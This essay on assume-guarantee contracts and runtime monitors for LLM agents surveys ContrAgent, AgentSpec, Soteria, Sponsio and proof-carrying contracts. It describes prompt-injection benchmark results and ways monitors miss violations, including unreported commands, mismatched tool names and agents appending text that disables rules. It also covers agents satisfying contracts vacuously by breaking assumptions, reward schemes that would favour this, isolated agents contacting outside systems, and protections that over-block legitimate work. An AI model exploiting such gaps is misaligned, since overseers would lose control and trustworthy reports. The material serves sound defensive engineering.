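In the paper's refund example, the assumption is "true", so it can never fail. If the agent proposes a $50 refund after an approval, the verdict is Fail, and ContrAgent blocks the call before any money moves.

Xiao and colleagues mention, without working it through, that a contract could also assume that a policy service supplies valid information. Suppose the service marks a reply as stale when its data is out of date, and the contract assumes

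always ¬stale

The table compares the verdicts on four recorded sessions in which nothing blocked the agent.

| Session | Verdict if the assumption is "true" | Verdict if the assumption is "always ¬stale" |
|---|---|---|
| Current reply, approval, $30 refund | Active | Active |
| Current reply, approval, $50 refund | Fail | Fail |
| Stale reply, approval, $50 refund | Fail | Idle |
| Current reply, approval, $50 refund, stale reply | Fail | Fail after the refund, Idle at the end |

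The third session shows the benefit of a separate assumption. With the new contract, an engineer would first find out why the policy service had stale data, instead of looking for a fault in the agent as they would with the original contract.

In the fourth session, the agent broke the limit while the service was working properly, yet the final verdict is Idle because a failed assumption takes precedence no matter when it occurs. Abadi and Lamport's stricter contracts avoid this problem by requiring the guarantee to outlast the assumption. If ContrAgent were checking calls live, it would block the $50 refund before the stale reply arrived. Anyone using it to review recorded sessions would need to check the order of the failures as well as the final verdict.

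ContrAgent also reacts to a failed assumption during a live session. It can withhold a stale tool result that violates the assumption, so the agent never reads it. Withholding the result doesn't undo anything the tool did to produce it.

A monitor can check only the observable part of an assumption. If the policy service returns a wrong limit but marks it as current, the condition "always ¬stale" still holds, so the monitor does not detect the error.

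### What ContrAgent's results are evidence for

Xiao and Liu list Sponsio Labs as an affiliation, and ContrAgent's code began as a version of the company's open-source monitor, Sponsio. According to Sponsio, the company is commercial and has a paid hosted service, so the results come partly from people with an interest in the product.

The live test used SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents follow written procedures in seven customer-service settings, such as a bank and a library. *Success* is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completes, and *safety* is the share of forbidden tasks that it correctly doesn't carry out. These are the averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025:

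| Protection | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The high safety score is less surprising given that the team compiled the contracts from the same procedures that determine which tasks are forbidden. The success score is stronger evidence, because the two other methods blocked or discouraged so much legitimate work. With a weaker model, ContrAgent's safety score stayed at 98%, while the score for putting the procedure in the prompt fell to 45%.

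The contracts did worse on recorded sessions, catching 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe sessions from 23 models and only 54.7% of the 95 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that the contracts didn't cover, but this doesn't obviously explain why the same contracts did so much better in the live test.

On the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo, ContrAgent lowered the attack success rate across 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3% without a detector for planted instructions. It treated a value as untrusted if it appeared in a tool's output but not in the user's message, and blocked consequential calls whose target was such a value. It wrongly interfered with 0.8% of legitimate work. A version with contracts learned from the attacks lowered the attack success rate to 1.7%, but it was tested on the same attacks.

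This test favours ContrAgent in two ways. It replayed recorded sessions and counted an attack as stopped at the first blocked call, although a real agent might have tried another route. It also exempted targets used by the benchmark's reference solution for each task, but an integrator has no list of such targets for future requests.

Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others planted false text in its answer. The remaining 18% used a tool with values that were legitimate in themselves, much like the diverted payments to known payees that NOMOS missed.

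These results are evidence that a monitor can enforce rules on an agent's calls, but they don't show how well ContrAgent monitors assumptions. Every formula that Xiao and colleagues print is a guarantee, and they don't report how many contracts in their libraries assume anything other than "true". For a third benchmark, they left out policy rules that depended on facts in the environment's database. Researchers still need to test, by deliberately making the environment fail, whether separate assumptions help operators find faults or respond to them sooner.

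### How AgentSpec and Soteria treat the environment

AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, uses rules with three parts: an event that triggers the rule, a test of the current situation and a response. A rule can test a condition in the environment, but AgentSpec has no separate way to state an assumption, so the rule's result doesn't show whether the agent misbehaved or a service broke.

Bensalem and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents. It did less well when He and colleagues compared it with their own system, Soteria. On airline tasks, 62% to 86% of sessions with AgentSpec were free of violations, depending on the model, compared with 58% to 82% for unprotected agents.

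Soteria comes closer to checking assumptions. Its plans are verified on the assumption that every tool satisfies its postcondition, and its monitor tests this whenever a tool returns. If the cancellation tool returns a reservation that is still open, Soteria stops the run. If the tool times out, Soteria reports the error to the agent, which can try again.

This distinction is worth copying because a wrong answer casts doubt on every earlier answer from the same tool, while a missing answer usually leaves the assumption intact. But Soteria's 100% conformance is again evidence about guarantees. It measures whether the agent's calls met their preconditions and followed the policies, not how often a tool broke its postcondition.

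The commercial product differs from all three. Its assumptions define when a rule applies, according to Sponsio's *Agent Safety Lifecycle Companion*, a file of instructions for coding assistants that set up the product. A typical assumption is that the agent has called the tool for modifying orders.

| System | Where a condition on the environment goes | What happens when it is false |
|---|---|---|
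| ContrAgent | A separate assumption | The verdict is Idle, and the monitor may withhold the result |
| AgentSpec | The test inside a rule, if anywhere | Whatever response the rule gives |
| Soteria | A tool's postcondition | The run stops |
| Sponsio | The condition for applying a rule | The rule stays silent |

An integrator who moves a contract between systems should check this first, because the same wording can stop an agent in one system and free it from a rule in the other.

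### Choosing a response

The usual response to a broken guarantee is to block the call. ContrAgent then sends the agent a message that names the contract and may suggest what to do instead, such as checking the policy before issuing the refund. Some agents still don't retry after a block, which lowered success on SOPBench's healthcare tasks from 90% to 83%. Soteria shows the agent the remaining steps of its verified plan so it can continue. Agent-C, described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, detects a forbidden action while the model is still writing it, then goes back and samples a permitted one. This requires control over the model's individual tokens, which many integrators don't have.

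When an assumption fails, the monitor has to change something that lasts beyond the current call. Blocking the call is a weaker response. For example, if a stranger's text has entered the agent's context, refusing one payment leaves the text there, where it can influence the next call.

When an assumption fails, the system can ask a person. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that treats each tool call as a proposal, which the surrounding program may authorise, refuse or send to the user for confirmation. The paper makes no claim of formal safety. Asking works best when the person can find out something the monitor can't, such as whether a landlord has changed banks. For an unattended agent, the default should be refusal, as with Progent's approvals.

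When an assumption fails, the system can also reduce the agent's authority. In the architecture of Bensalem and colleagues, the layer that checks the agent's surroundings limits how independently the agent may act, which actions and tools it may use, and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. When conditions get worse, the layer can only tighten these limits. For example, an agent that has read a stranger's email could lose its payment tool but keep sorting documents.

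The last option is to restart from a clean state, meaning one saved before the assumption failed. Suppose the monitor detects on Thursday that outsiders have been able to edit a shared folder since Tuesday. A state saved on Wednesday isn't clean, even though the monitor had not yet raised an alert. The monitor should therefore record when each assumption was last known to hold, and someone should review everything the agent did after that time.

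The right response depends on the assumption, as these examples suggest:

| Failed assumption | First response | What still needs attention |
|---|---|---|
| Only the owner's programs connect | Close the connection and replace the access token | Commands that arrived through it |
| Staff wrote everything the agent has read | Remove tools that send, pay or delete | Notes and summaries based on the text |
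| At most two compactions since the last restart | Restart with the user's original messages | Unfinished tasks |
| The policy service has current data | Refuse refunds and continue other work | Refunds since the data became stale |

The integrator should choose these responses before deployment and write them beside the assumptions. Otherwise, whoever gets an alert will have to work out what damage the agent could have done, even though the ranking of assumptions by damage already contains that information.

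### The cost of false alarms

Even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when real violations are rare. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 calls a day, of which two are harmful. A monitor that catches 95% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 22 alerts a day, and 20 of them will be false. A person reviewing these alerts will soon expect each new one to be false.

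When nobody reviews false alarms, they can also prevent a persistent agent from finishing most long tasks. If a monitor wrongly stops one call in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 63% of thousand-call runs, though the same error rate can look negligible in a short test.

Many false alarms come from rules that are broader than their authors intended. Sponsio gives the example of a policy against destructive commands on Amazon's cloud service. A rule that matches every command beginning with `aws` would also block a harmless request to list files, so the rule should require both the provider's name and a verb such as "delete". Rules can also be too narrow. If someone writes a file limit after seeing only examples ending in `.md`, the rule may count only those files, and the agent can then exceed the limit with any other kind.

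Breaking a correct rule does not always justify stopping an agent. In recorded customer-service sessions, Claude 3.7 broke at least one rule on every task that it completed in all four attempts. In 97% to 99% of its successful sessions, it broke the rule against sending text to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. When Xiao and colleagues left that rule out, the share of tasks completed in all four attempts without a violation rose from zero to between 19% and 59%, depending on the setting. Violations of that rule were real, but an operator would probably want to log them and block only unauthorised refunds.

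Sponsio's recommended procedure deals with some of these problems. The monitor first runs in *observe mode*, which records violations without blocking anything. After a day or so of real use, the operator sorts the alerts into real violations and false alarms and corrects the rules. Before switching on blocking, the operator replays a representative session to see what the monitor would have blocked.

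Observe mode leaves the agent unprotected, so it is unsuitable for an action that could do serious damage the first time. An integrator can block payments and deletions from the start and observe everything else. A trial that raises few or no alerts also shows little about rare events. For example, if no strangers send messages during a week-long trial, the authorship rules have nothing to flag.

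Sponsio can also learn new rules and thresholds from recorded sessions. If an agent that used to send five emails per session now sends twelve, the tool may propose raising the limit. Raising it is sensible if the workload grew, but dangerous if somebody has taken control of the agent. Sponsio's guidance is to avoid learning from periods that include an incident, but operators can follow it only if they have noticed the incident.

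### The monitor's own assumptions

A monitor is also a reused component. Xiao and colleagues describe their contracts as portable between agents that share a tool interface, and state that the monitor relies on the harness to report events faithfully. If a new harness runs some commands without reporting them, the contracts will appear to hold even if those commands violate them.

Rules also depend on tool names. A rule that limits `exec` does nothing in an agent whose equivalent tool is called `run_bash`, unless the integrator maps one name to the other. Sponsio lists mismatched names among the common reasons a rule never takes effect, along with the program dropping a rule it can't interpret. In both cases the operator sees no violations, just as they would if the agent were following the rule. The simplest test is to break each important rule on purpose, using harmless copies of the tools,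 and confirm that the monitor responds.

Sponsio also has stricter rules for *subagents*, which a main agent launches to do part of a task. In the code editor Cursor, Sponsio recognises subagents from a list in a file. If someone deletes that file during a session, Sponsio applies the main agent's looser rules to subagents that are already running. The documentation describes this behaviour, so an integrator can protect the file or arrange for the session to stop if it disappears.

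The agent must not be able to rewrite the monitor's rules. Sponsio stops a coding assistant from directly editing the rules that govern its own tool calls. In the separate file that governs the agent under development, Sponsio lets the assistant add text but not change or remove any. The added text can still disable an existing rule or give it an extra assumption. Under the contract algebra, a contract with an extra assumption doesn't refine the old one, however small the edit. A reviewer should therefore compare what the old and new rules permit, as Progent's solver does for permissions.

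### Contracts that hold because their assumptions failed

Once an assumption is false, the component satisfies its contract whatever it does, which logicians call *vacuous* satisfaction. This assigns responsibility fairly, since the turnstile controller is not to blame for a faulty damper. But it is dangerous as a rule for a running agent, because the contract stops restricting the component when something has already gone wrong.

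The agent may cause the failure. Suppose a refund contract assumes that the policy service never returns an error. If the agent queries an order that doesn't exist, the service returns an error, the assumption fails, and the contract no longer limits refunds. ContrAgent's rule that assumptions may mention only the environment doesn't prevent this, because the agent's query determines the service's response. The agent can also cause the failure by accident, for example by mistyping an order number.

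Sponsio's documentation has a similar case, a rule that requires a separate confirmation before each command. For systems that don't have a confirmation step yet, the documentation suggests adding the assumption that the confirmation tool has been called, so the rule doesn't apply until then. This makes it easier to introduce the rule gradually. But if the agent decides when to call that tool, it can run any number of commands without confirmation by never calling it.

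Xiao and colleagues suggest turning contracts into rewards for training models, which could make the problem worse. Their scale ranks Fail lowest, Active in the middle and Idle highest. Training that followed this order would reward an agent more for breaking its assumptions than for keeping its guarantees.

Agents can break an assumption of isolation. In an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with one another and reached outside systems.

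Researchers in *reactive synthesis*, which generates a controller automatically from a specification, have studied this problem for years. Suppose a specification requires an agent to answer every support ticket, assuming that a human reviewer repeatedly empties the approval queue. A synthesis program might produce an agent that keeps adding requests so that the queue never empties. This makes the assumption false, so the agent meets its specification without answering a ticket.

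*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem et al., 2014) proposes four goals for avoiding such results. A system should meet its guarantees when the assumptions hold, do as much as it can when they don't, keep trying when success isn't certain, and help the environment meet the assumptions where possible. Each existing method the paper reviews falls short of at least one goal.

*Environmentally-Friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) offers a more specific repair: the system must always leave the environment able to satisfy the assumption. An agent that floods the queue violates this requirement because the reviewer can no longer empty it. The paper's algorithm works for a widely used class of specifications, and its worst-case running time grows no faster than the standard method's.

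These algorithms need a precise model of the system and its environment, so an integrator can't apply them directly to a language model but can use the same ideas for the harness and the contracts.

Some guarantees don't need the assumption. "No refund exceeds $42" can hold whether or not the policy service works, so it belongs in a separate contract whose only assumption is "true". The harness should also block agent actions that could break its assumptions, such as changing network settings, giving outsiders access to a trusted folder or editing the monitor's files. The agent can't avoid influencing some assumptions, for example when it sends questions to the policy service. If one of those assumptions fails, the failure should never count as a pass.

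The response to a failure can itself be part of the guarantee. Phan-Minh and Murray, in *Contracts of Reactivity*, developed a theory of contracts centred on reacting to failures. For the refund agent, a simple version would be

always(stale → ((¬refund until current) ∨ always ¬refund))

where "current" means that the service has returned up-to-date information. After a stale reply, the agent may issue no refund until a current reply arrives, or none for the rest of the session if it never does. Stale data now triggers a duty that the monitor can enforce, instead of excusing the agent from one. Some customers will wait longer for their money, and the operator has to decide how long that is acceptable before a person takes over.

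## Deciding whether a component may be reused

Monitoring only starts once a component is running, so somebody must first decide whether the evidence for its assumptions is good enough to justify switching it on. Makers of cars, aircraft and security products face this decision whenever they buy a component from someone else, and their industries have rules about who is responsible for the supplier's assumptions.

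### Rules for cars, aircraft and security products

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for the safety of electronics and software in road vehicles. It calls a component that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind, such as a brake controller for sale to several car-makers, a *safety element out of context*. The supplier writes down the safety requirements it expects the component to face and its assumptions about the rest of the vehicle, for example that another unit will cut the power within 50 milliseconds of an error signal. The car-maker must confirm that each assumption is true of the real vehicle. If one is false, the car-maker analyses the effect and either shows that the mismatch is harmless, changes the vehicle, or has the component changed.

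The aviation rules go into more detail. FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004) is guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for software such as libraries and operating systems, and the FAA still lists it as active. Companies can choose another route to approval, but those that choose this one must follow it. Airborne software has to meet a list of objectives in a standard called DO-178B. For each objective, the component's developer records:

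- how much credit the component should get towards the objective (full, partial or none)
- what the developer assumes about how integrators will use the component
- the evidence
- the work that remains for the integrator.

A developer might assume that integrators will keep the same compiler and settings. The integrator has to validate every such assumption. If one is false, the integrator gets no credit for the objective that relied on it and has to meet that objective another way.

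Once the FAA has approved a first product containing the component, it writes an acceptance letter that later projects can use. The letter includes the assumptions, but it does not approve the component for any other aircraft, and it stops applying if anyone changes the component. The developer must keep a list of everyone who uses the component and agree with them on how to share reports of in-service problems.

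Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products such as firewalls and smart cards. The vendor lists the threats the product should resist and states assumptions about its surroundings, for example that administrators are trustworthy. Each assumption leads to at least one *security objective for the operational environment*, which people or equipment outside the product must achieve. Evaluators check that these objectives cover the assumptions and that the manual tells buyers how to achieve them. They don't visit the buyer's site, and they evaluate the product as if the objectives were already met.

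| Rules | What the supplier writes | Who must discharge it | What happens if nobody can |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Expected requirements and assumptions about the rest of the vehicle | The car-maker or other integrator | The integrator justifies the mismatch, or somebody changes the vehicle or the component |
| FAA guidance | Assumptions and remaining work for each objective | The integrator, or the company seeking approval | The integrator gets no credit for that objective |
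| Common Criteria | Objectives for the operational environment | The buyer or operator | The product may not provide the security that the evaluators confirmed |

The FAA's approach is probably the best model for agents because it ties each assumption to a claim, so an integrator who finds a false assumption knows which claim no longer has support. Current practice with agents is closer to Common Criteria, since vendors publish warnings and nobody checks whether operators follow them.

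The FAA's rule that any change ends the acceptance would be hard to apply to agents, because their components change so often. Refinement partly solves this, because a tool's acceptance can carry over to a new version that provably refines the old one. Nobody can prove this for a new version of a language model, so the integrator has to repeat the tests.

Suppliers also can't always state a limit in advance. Huber's *Consider FAA AC 20-148* discusses this problem for RTEMS, an operating system for devices that must respond within fixed times. Because RTEMS runs on many kinds of hardware, it is hard to promise that an operation will finish within a certain time. The FAA requires the integrator to measure timing and memory use on the actual machine.

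*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025), a survey of people who build autonomous systems such as spacecraft software, provides some evidence that the environment is a common source of trouble in reuse. Of 29 respondents who answered a question about reuse difficulties, 11% called uncertain operating conditions a major difficulty and 29% a moderate one, the highest combined share of any difficulty listed. Only 19% of 33 respondents said they had specifically verified the artifacts they reused, and of 32 respondents, a quarter reported bugs due to reuse.

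These numbers are small, since 11% of 29 is about three people. The answers also date from 2019, when only 12% of the autonomous components in the survey used machine learning. They are weak evidence of how often reuse fails in today's agents, but the low rate of verification is a reason to make somebody responsible for it.

### What agent components declare today

Many agent components already come with descriptions that could state their assumptions about the environment. For example, in the 2025 versions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool's author can add optional *tool annotations* that indicate whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes can destroy anything, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool interacts with an "open world" of outside parties.

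Most of these annotations describe the tool's behaviour, so they are closer to guarantees than assumptions. The open-world label is the closest to a statement about who writes the tool's data, but it can mislead. In the protocol's own example, web search is open and a memory tool is closed, yet a memory tool can return a stranger's text that the agent saved last week. Under the specification, client programs are not to trust annotations from servers they don't trust. The protocol doesn't check annotations against the code, so a tool marked as read-only could still delete files.

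Agent Skills is a format for folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when it needs them. Its optional `compatibility` field holds up to 500 characters about the skill's requirements, such as a particular product, a software package or internet access. Because the field is free text, an author could also write "Only staff can edit the project folder" or "Start a new session every day". The format's validator can check how long this text is, but not whether it is true.

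Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describe a language model's intended uses, the uses its developers advise against, and its test results. AI companies now often publish system cards too, which may report how a model behaved with tools or how often it followed planted instructions. An integrator can take the test conditions for the model's contract from these documents. But they are written for people to read, and their results were not obtained with the integrator's own harness, even if an outside evaluator has confirmed them.

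| Field | Assumptions it can express | What checks them |
|---|---|---|
| MCP tool annotations | Roughly, whether outsiders are involved. Nothing about connections or running time | Nothing in the protocol |
| `compatibility` in Agent Skills | Any that fit in 500 characters | A validator checks only the format |
| Model and system cards | Intended uses and test conditions | Outside evaluators check some results, but not in the integrator's system |

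A few structured fields would help more than longer documents. A component could declare the longest run its author tested, the authentication it requires and the permissions it expects. The harness could compare these with its own settings and not start if they conflict, much as OpenClaw's gateway does not accept connections from other machines without authentication. A person would still have to check who can write to a folder.

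### How far written assumptions protect

The best-known published list of assumptions belongs to seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart). Its developers proved that its C code meets its specification. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what that proof takes for granted:

- About 340 lines of low-level assembly code are correct, in the version for ARM processors.
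- The hardware works as expected, and the kernel manages its caches correctly.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or behave properly.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model of the hardware includes every channel through which information could escape.

The seL4 developers say that the last assumption listed for their proof is false, because the model leaves out timing channels. The proof therefore shows only that secrets don't leak through the channels in the model. A list of assumptions can protect an integrator even when one of them is false. For example, someone who plans to run two competing companies' software on one processor learns from the list that they need separate protection against timing leaks.

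The list also greatly reduces what people have to inspect. An integrator can check whether a new network card writes directly to memory and, if so, whether anyone has verified its driver, instead of reviewing the whole kernel. The project provides some of the assumptions in a form that a proof tool can read, and a forum thread, *Which code is verified?*, identifies the files that contain the assumptions about the machine and start-up. The integrator also has to check the kernel's configuration, because not every property of seL4 has been proven on every platform.

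The seL4 developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions instead, because these are "much more likely to cause problems". A study of other verified software supports this. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. Each came with a machine-checked proof. The researchers reviewed the code, fed the systems damaged network traffic and files, and found 16 bugs:

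| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| The *shim layer*, unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
| The verification tools | 3 |
| The specification | 2 |
| The verified protocols | 0 |

The study took more than eight months and included a specific search for bugs in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. It also found many protocol bugs in mature unverified systems, so the proofs seem to have worked well where they applied.

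Several of the bugs came from false assumptions about the network. The Chapar system used an algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicated update could overwrite newer data. Verdi, another system, assumed that a client's request would arrive in one piece, and its server crashed when only part of one arrived. Verdi also let a client hide a second command inside the name of a piece of data, which is the same kind of mistake as an agent treating a stranger's email as an instruction.

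The algorithm was known to need a reliable network, but nobody had made sure that the code around it provided one. Fonseca and colleagues found that the faulty connecting code was typically only a few hundred lines long. They built a set of tests for this code that detected 13 of the 16 bugs. In an agent, the corresponding code includes the adapters that turn a model's output into tool calls and the functions that put tool results back into the conversation. An integrator with little time should test these first.

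The study covered only three research prototypes and concentrated on their source code and specifications, so it may have missed faults elsewhere. It also didn't measure how many failures the written assumptions prevented.

Suppliers can also leave out something they don't know will matter. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) recalls a 1995 account of a system built from components that were designed for reuse. The developers of those components had tried in good faith to document them, but several components were each built to control the program's main loop. That choice was reasonable for each component on its own, and the conflict appeared only when somebody combined them.

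### An agent that must prove each action is safe

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) is the fullest attempt so far to apply these ideas to agents. In their system, an agent must supply a mathematical proof with every tool call. A program called the *Airlock* checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard, so the system leaves finding it to the untrusted agent.

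In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. Under the contract, the agent may commit at most €2,000, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. A language model that both sides chose in advance rates the hotels. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee, which it releases when the agent proves that the job is done.

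Each tool comes with a *model*, D, which describes every state the tool might lead to, including states partway through the call. Let C be the contract's rules, i the input to the call, and v what the agent can see. For every possible current state s that matches v and satisfies C, the agent must prove

(∃s′ D(i, s, s′)) ∧ (∀s′ (D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)))

The second half means that every state the call might lead to obeys the contract. Suppose the agent has already committed €1,800 and tries to book a hotel room that could cost up to €260 with fees. The tool's model includes a state with €2,060 committed, so no valid proof exists. A room that costs at most €200 would pass if it has the required rating.

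The first half means that the model covers this call. Without it, a call outside the model would satisfy the second half vacuously and could run with no guarantee about its effects. The formula avoids the weakness of contracts that stop restricting an agent once an assumption fails. The full version also requires the proof to account for changes that may happen while the Airlock checks it.

In a sample session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, and later tries to send the passport to an address given in a planted message. The hotel has no qualifying rating and the address isn't on the approved list, so neither call can have a valid proof. The Airlock blocks both without having to detect the agency's motive or the prompt injection.

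### What is proved and what is assumed

Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the protection the parties specified holds in the real world from the moment the contract starts until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. They provide a version of the proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematics. But the result depends on seven conditions:

| | Condition | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
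| A1 | The proof checker accepts only true statements | A small, well-tested checker, perhaps with a second one for comparison |
| A2 | Each tool's model covers every state the tool can reach | Proofs about the tool's code, and evidence about outside services |
| A3 | The contract starts in a state that obeys the rules, and the Airlock's own actions keep it there | A proof for each contract before it starts |
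| A4 | The Airlock runs as specified and executes only the call it checked | Open software, and hardware that reports which software is running |
| A5 | The Airlock's records continue to describe the world correctly | Proofs about how the tools keep records, and commitments from outside services |
| A6 | If the records obey the rules, the world is safe | A proof, once the parties have defined "safe" |
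| A7 | The agent can act only through the Airlock | A sandbox with no other route to the outside |

They proved that the seven conditions together imply safety. Whether the conditions hold is a separate question for each deployment, and proof can answer only part of it, as the third column shows. A5 and A6 correspond to the environmental facts, W, in Jackson and Zave's scheme, which Ciliberto and colleagues cite. The checker works with records of payments and bookings, and these two conditions connect the records to actual money and hotel rooms.

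None of the conditions requires the agent to be honest or competent. This is a large advantage over a contract that relies on how often a language model behaved well in tests, because the integrator can replace the agent without repeating the measurement.

A7, isolation, makes this possible because it lets the integrator study each tool with no agent running. Without it, the agent could, for example, delete messages directly while one of the Airlock's tools was reading the mailbox, so the tool's model would have to cover everything any agent might do to the mailbox. Ciliberto and colleagues proved that, with isolation, no agent can cause a tool to have effects beyond those the integrator has already considered.

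The integrator must provide that isolation, for example with a container that holds no passwords and has no network connection except to the company that runs the language model. That company still receives whatever the agent sees, so the parties must decide whether to allow this. Isolation also doesn't stop a hotel or a payment company from misbehaving.

### Combining reusable modules

Writing all this again for every contract would be slow, so Ciliberto and colleagues package tools into *capability modules*. A module contains tools, models of what they do, a statement of what their records mean, and a description of what can change while no tool is running. Its proofs apply in any contract that meets the module's conditions.

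Their payment module shows how this works:

1. The tool writes each payment instruction, with its recipient and spending limit, in a protected register.
2. Only then does it send the instruction to the payment company.
3. The register keeps the entry even if no reply arrives.

The order matters because the company may charge the account as soon as it receives the instruction. The module depends on two assumptions, that nothing else can change the register and that nobody can send an instruction any other way. If both are true, the register contains every instruction the company might act on. A third assumption is that the company respects the spending limits, which no proof about the tool can establish.

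Two modules that work separately may still interfere with each other. If U and V are tools from different modules, and E stands for the effects a tool can have, the modules are compatible only if

E(U and V together) ⇒ E(U) ∧ E(V)

While both tools run, each module must already allow for every change that occurs in its own part of the world. For example, a charge from an earlier payment may arrive while the agent is booking a hotel, because the payment module allows for such charges. But if the booking tool can also access the payment account and sends it an instruction directly, that instruction won't be in the payment module's register, so the proof about the register no longer applies. Keeping separate records doesn't prevent this, so the integrator has to look for resources that the two modules share.

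Combining modules can also change what a record has to mean. "The hotel confirmed the booking on Monday" stays true if the hotel cancels on Tuesday, but "the room is booked" doesn't. A module that only needs the first statement to be true can't support a contract that relies on the second, unless the hotel commits to holding the room.

### Giving each remaining assumption an owner

After listing the conditions that a contract depends on, the parties decide how to handle each one. Ciliberto and colleagues describe four options, which the parties can combine:

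- *Proof*: somebody proves the condition from other stated conditions. The payment module's author can prove that the tool always writes to the register before it sends.
- *Assigned responsibility*: a named party undertakes to keep the condition true. The payment company can undertake to reject instructions that lack the right credentials.
- *Mitigation*: tests or monitoring make a failure less likely or less harmful. The Airlock's operator can compare the register with the company's statements.
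- *Accepted risk*: the parties know the condition may fail and go ahead anyway. The family may accept that its definition of a safe trip leaves something out.

The resulting tree links the overall promise to everything supporting it. If the payment company changes its access rules, the tree shows which contracts need review. Such a tree would have helped with several of the failures in OpenClaw, where nobody could easily tell which parts relied on the same assumption about local connections.

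A party that accepts responsibility still has to supply evidence. Promising to pay for damage settles who bears the cost of a failure, but it doesn't make the failure less likely, and payment can't undo some failures, such as a passport ending up with a stranger. Ciliberto and colleagues make the same distinction between compensation and prevention.

The contract itself can also be wrong. For example, a travel contract might require a flight and a hotel but not require their dates to match, so an agent could satisfy every rule and still arrange a useless trip. The language model that rates hotels is another weak point, because a hotel could write its description to win a high rating. The Airlock would then correctly enforce a rule based on that rating.

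The design is still untested in practice. Ciliberto and colleagues leave it to later work to determine whether people can write good contracts, whether agents can find proofs in time, and what resources the whole system needs. They have also developed it for only one agent under one contract.

### What the checking costs

Formal proof used to take too much work to be practical for nearly all software. The original verification of seL4 took about 20 person-years. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that language models can now find formal proofs at scale, which removes much of the work of writing them by hand. They cite a 2026 project that used a language model to develop a substantial proof that a compiler works correctly.

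If a proof has bounds, an integrator needs to copy them into the contract. Suppose a proof shows that a library for reading files can't crash with a memory error, but covers only programs that do one thing at a time, with inputs up to a fixed size. The proof doesn't cover an agent that runs several searches at once or reads a larger file. The library may still work for that agent, but the integrator would need other evidence.

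Ammann (2026), in a plan for a research programme to speed up verification, argues that AI now writes software faster than we can check it. Making proofs easier to produce should narrow that gap. It will probably help less with environmental assumptions, because a proof about a search tool can't show who has permission to write to a mailbox. As proofs become easier, integrators should spend more of their time on such questions.

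Reuse can spread the remaining work across projects. The FAA expects the first project to put extra effort into making a component reusable, and later projects to need less. For agents, a tool's author could publish the assumptions and tests once, and each integrator would only have to run the tests and answer the questions about the new system.

The effort should also depend on what could go wrong. Shaw argues that we should require more confidence as the consequences of failure and the degree of automation increase, since a person is less likely to notice a problem in an automated system. She also warns that successful products tend to take on new responsibilities. A tool that only reads a lunch menu may need a few lines of checks. If someone later lets it order the food, they should review it again.

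### An acceptance record

An integrator can put all this into one table with a row for each important assumption. A row is acceptable if the evidence shows that the assumption holds. If it doesn't hold, the integrator may be able to change the system so that it does, or change the component so that it needs less. Otherwise, somebody with the authority to do so can accept the risk of loss. If none of these is possible, the component isn't ready for reuse.

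The record below is for an invented case. Dora wrote a search tool for her laptop, where it searched documents her colleagues had written and ran only while she was working. Her company wants to reuse version 1.4.2 in an agent that runs all the time, searches the company's mailbox and drafts replies to suppliers. The worst likely result is that a stranger tricks the agent into sending out private mail, so a person must approve every message before it leaves the company. Eve, the managing director, approved the reuse on 4 December 2026 on the terms in the table.

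| Assumption | Evidence | Check while running | Owner | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's harness can use the tool | Connections without the access token failed from another machine, container, user account and web page | The tool won't start without a token. Ann repeats the tests after any network change | Ann, operations | 1 March 2027 |
| Staff wrote everything the tool returns. *False for the mailbox.* New condition: each passage has a label showing whether an outsider could have written it | Marked sentences arrived with the right label when Ben sent them directly, in an attachment and through a colleague's forwarded email | The harness treats unlabelled text as an outsider's and shows the label to whoever approves a reply | Ben, security | 1 February 2027 |
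| Somebody restarts the tool every day | During a 72-hour test, memory use stayed level and results matched those of a fresh copy | The harness restarts the tool every 24 hours and alerts Ann if this fails | Ann, operations | 1 March 2027 |
| Only one copy uses the search index | Two copies damaged the index in a test. Dora added a lock, and 50 repeat tests caused no damage | A second copy refuses to start | Dora, developer | 1 June 2027 |
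| The tool's mailbox key can only read | Attempts to send, move and delete messages with the key failed | The key expires every 24 hours, and Ben repeats the attempts monthly | Ben, security | 1 February 2027 |
| No document is longer than 20,000 words | The longest existing message has 3,000 words, but future attachments could be longer | The tool rejects longer documents and reports an error | Dora, developer | 1 June 2027 |
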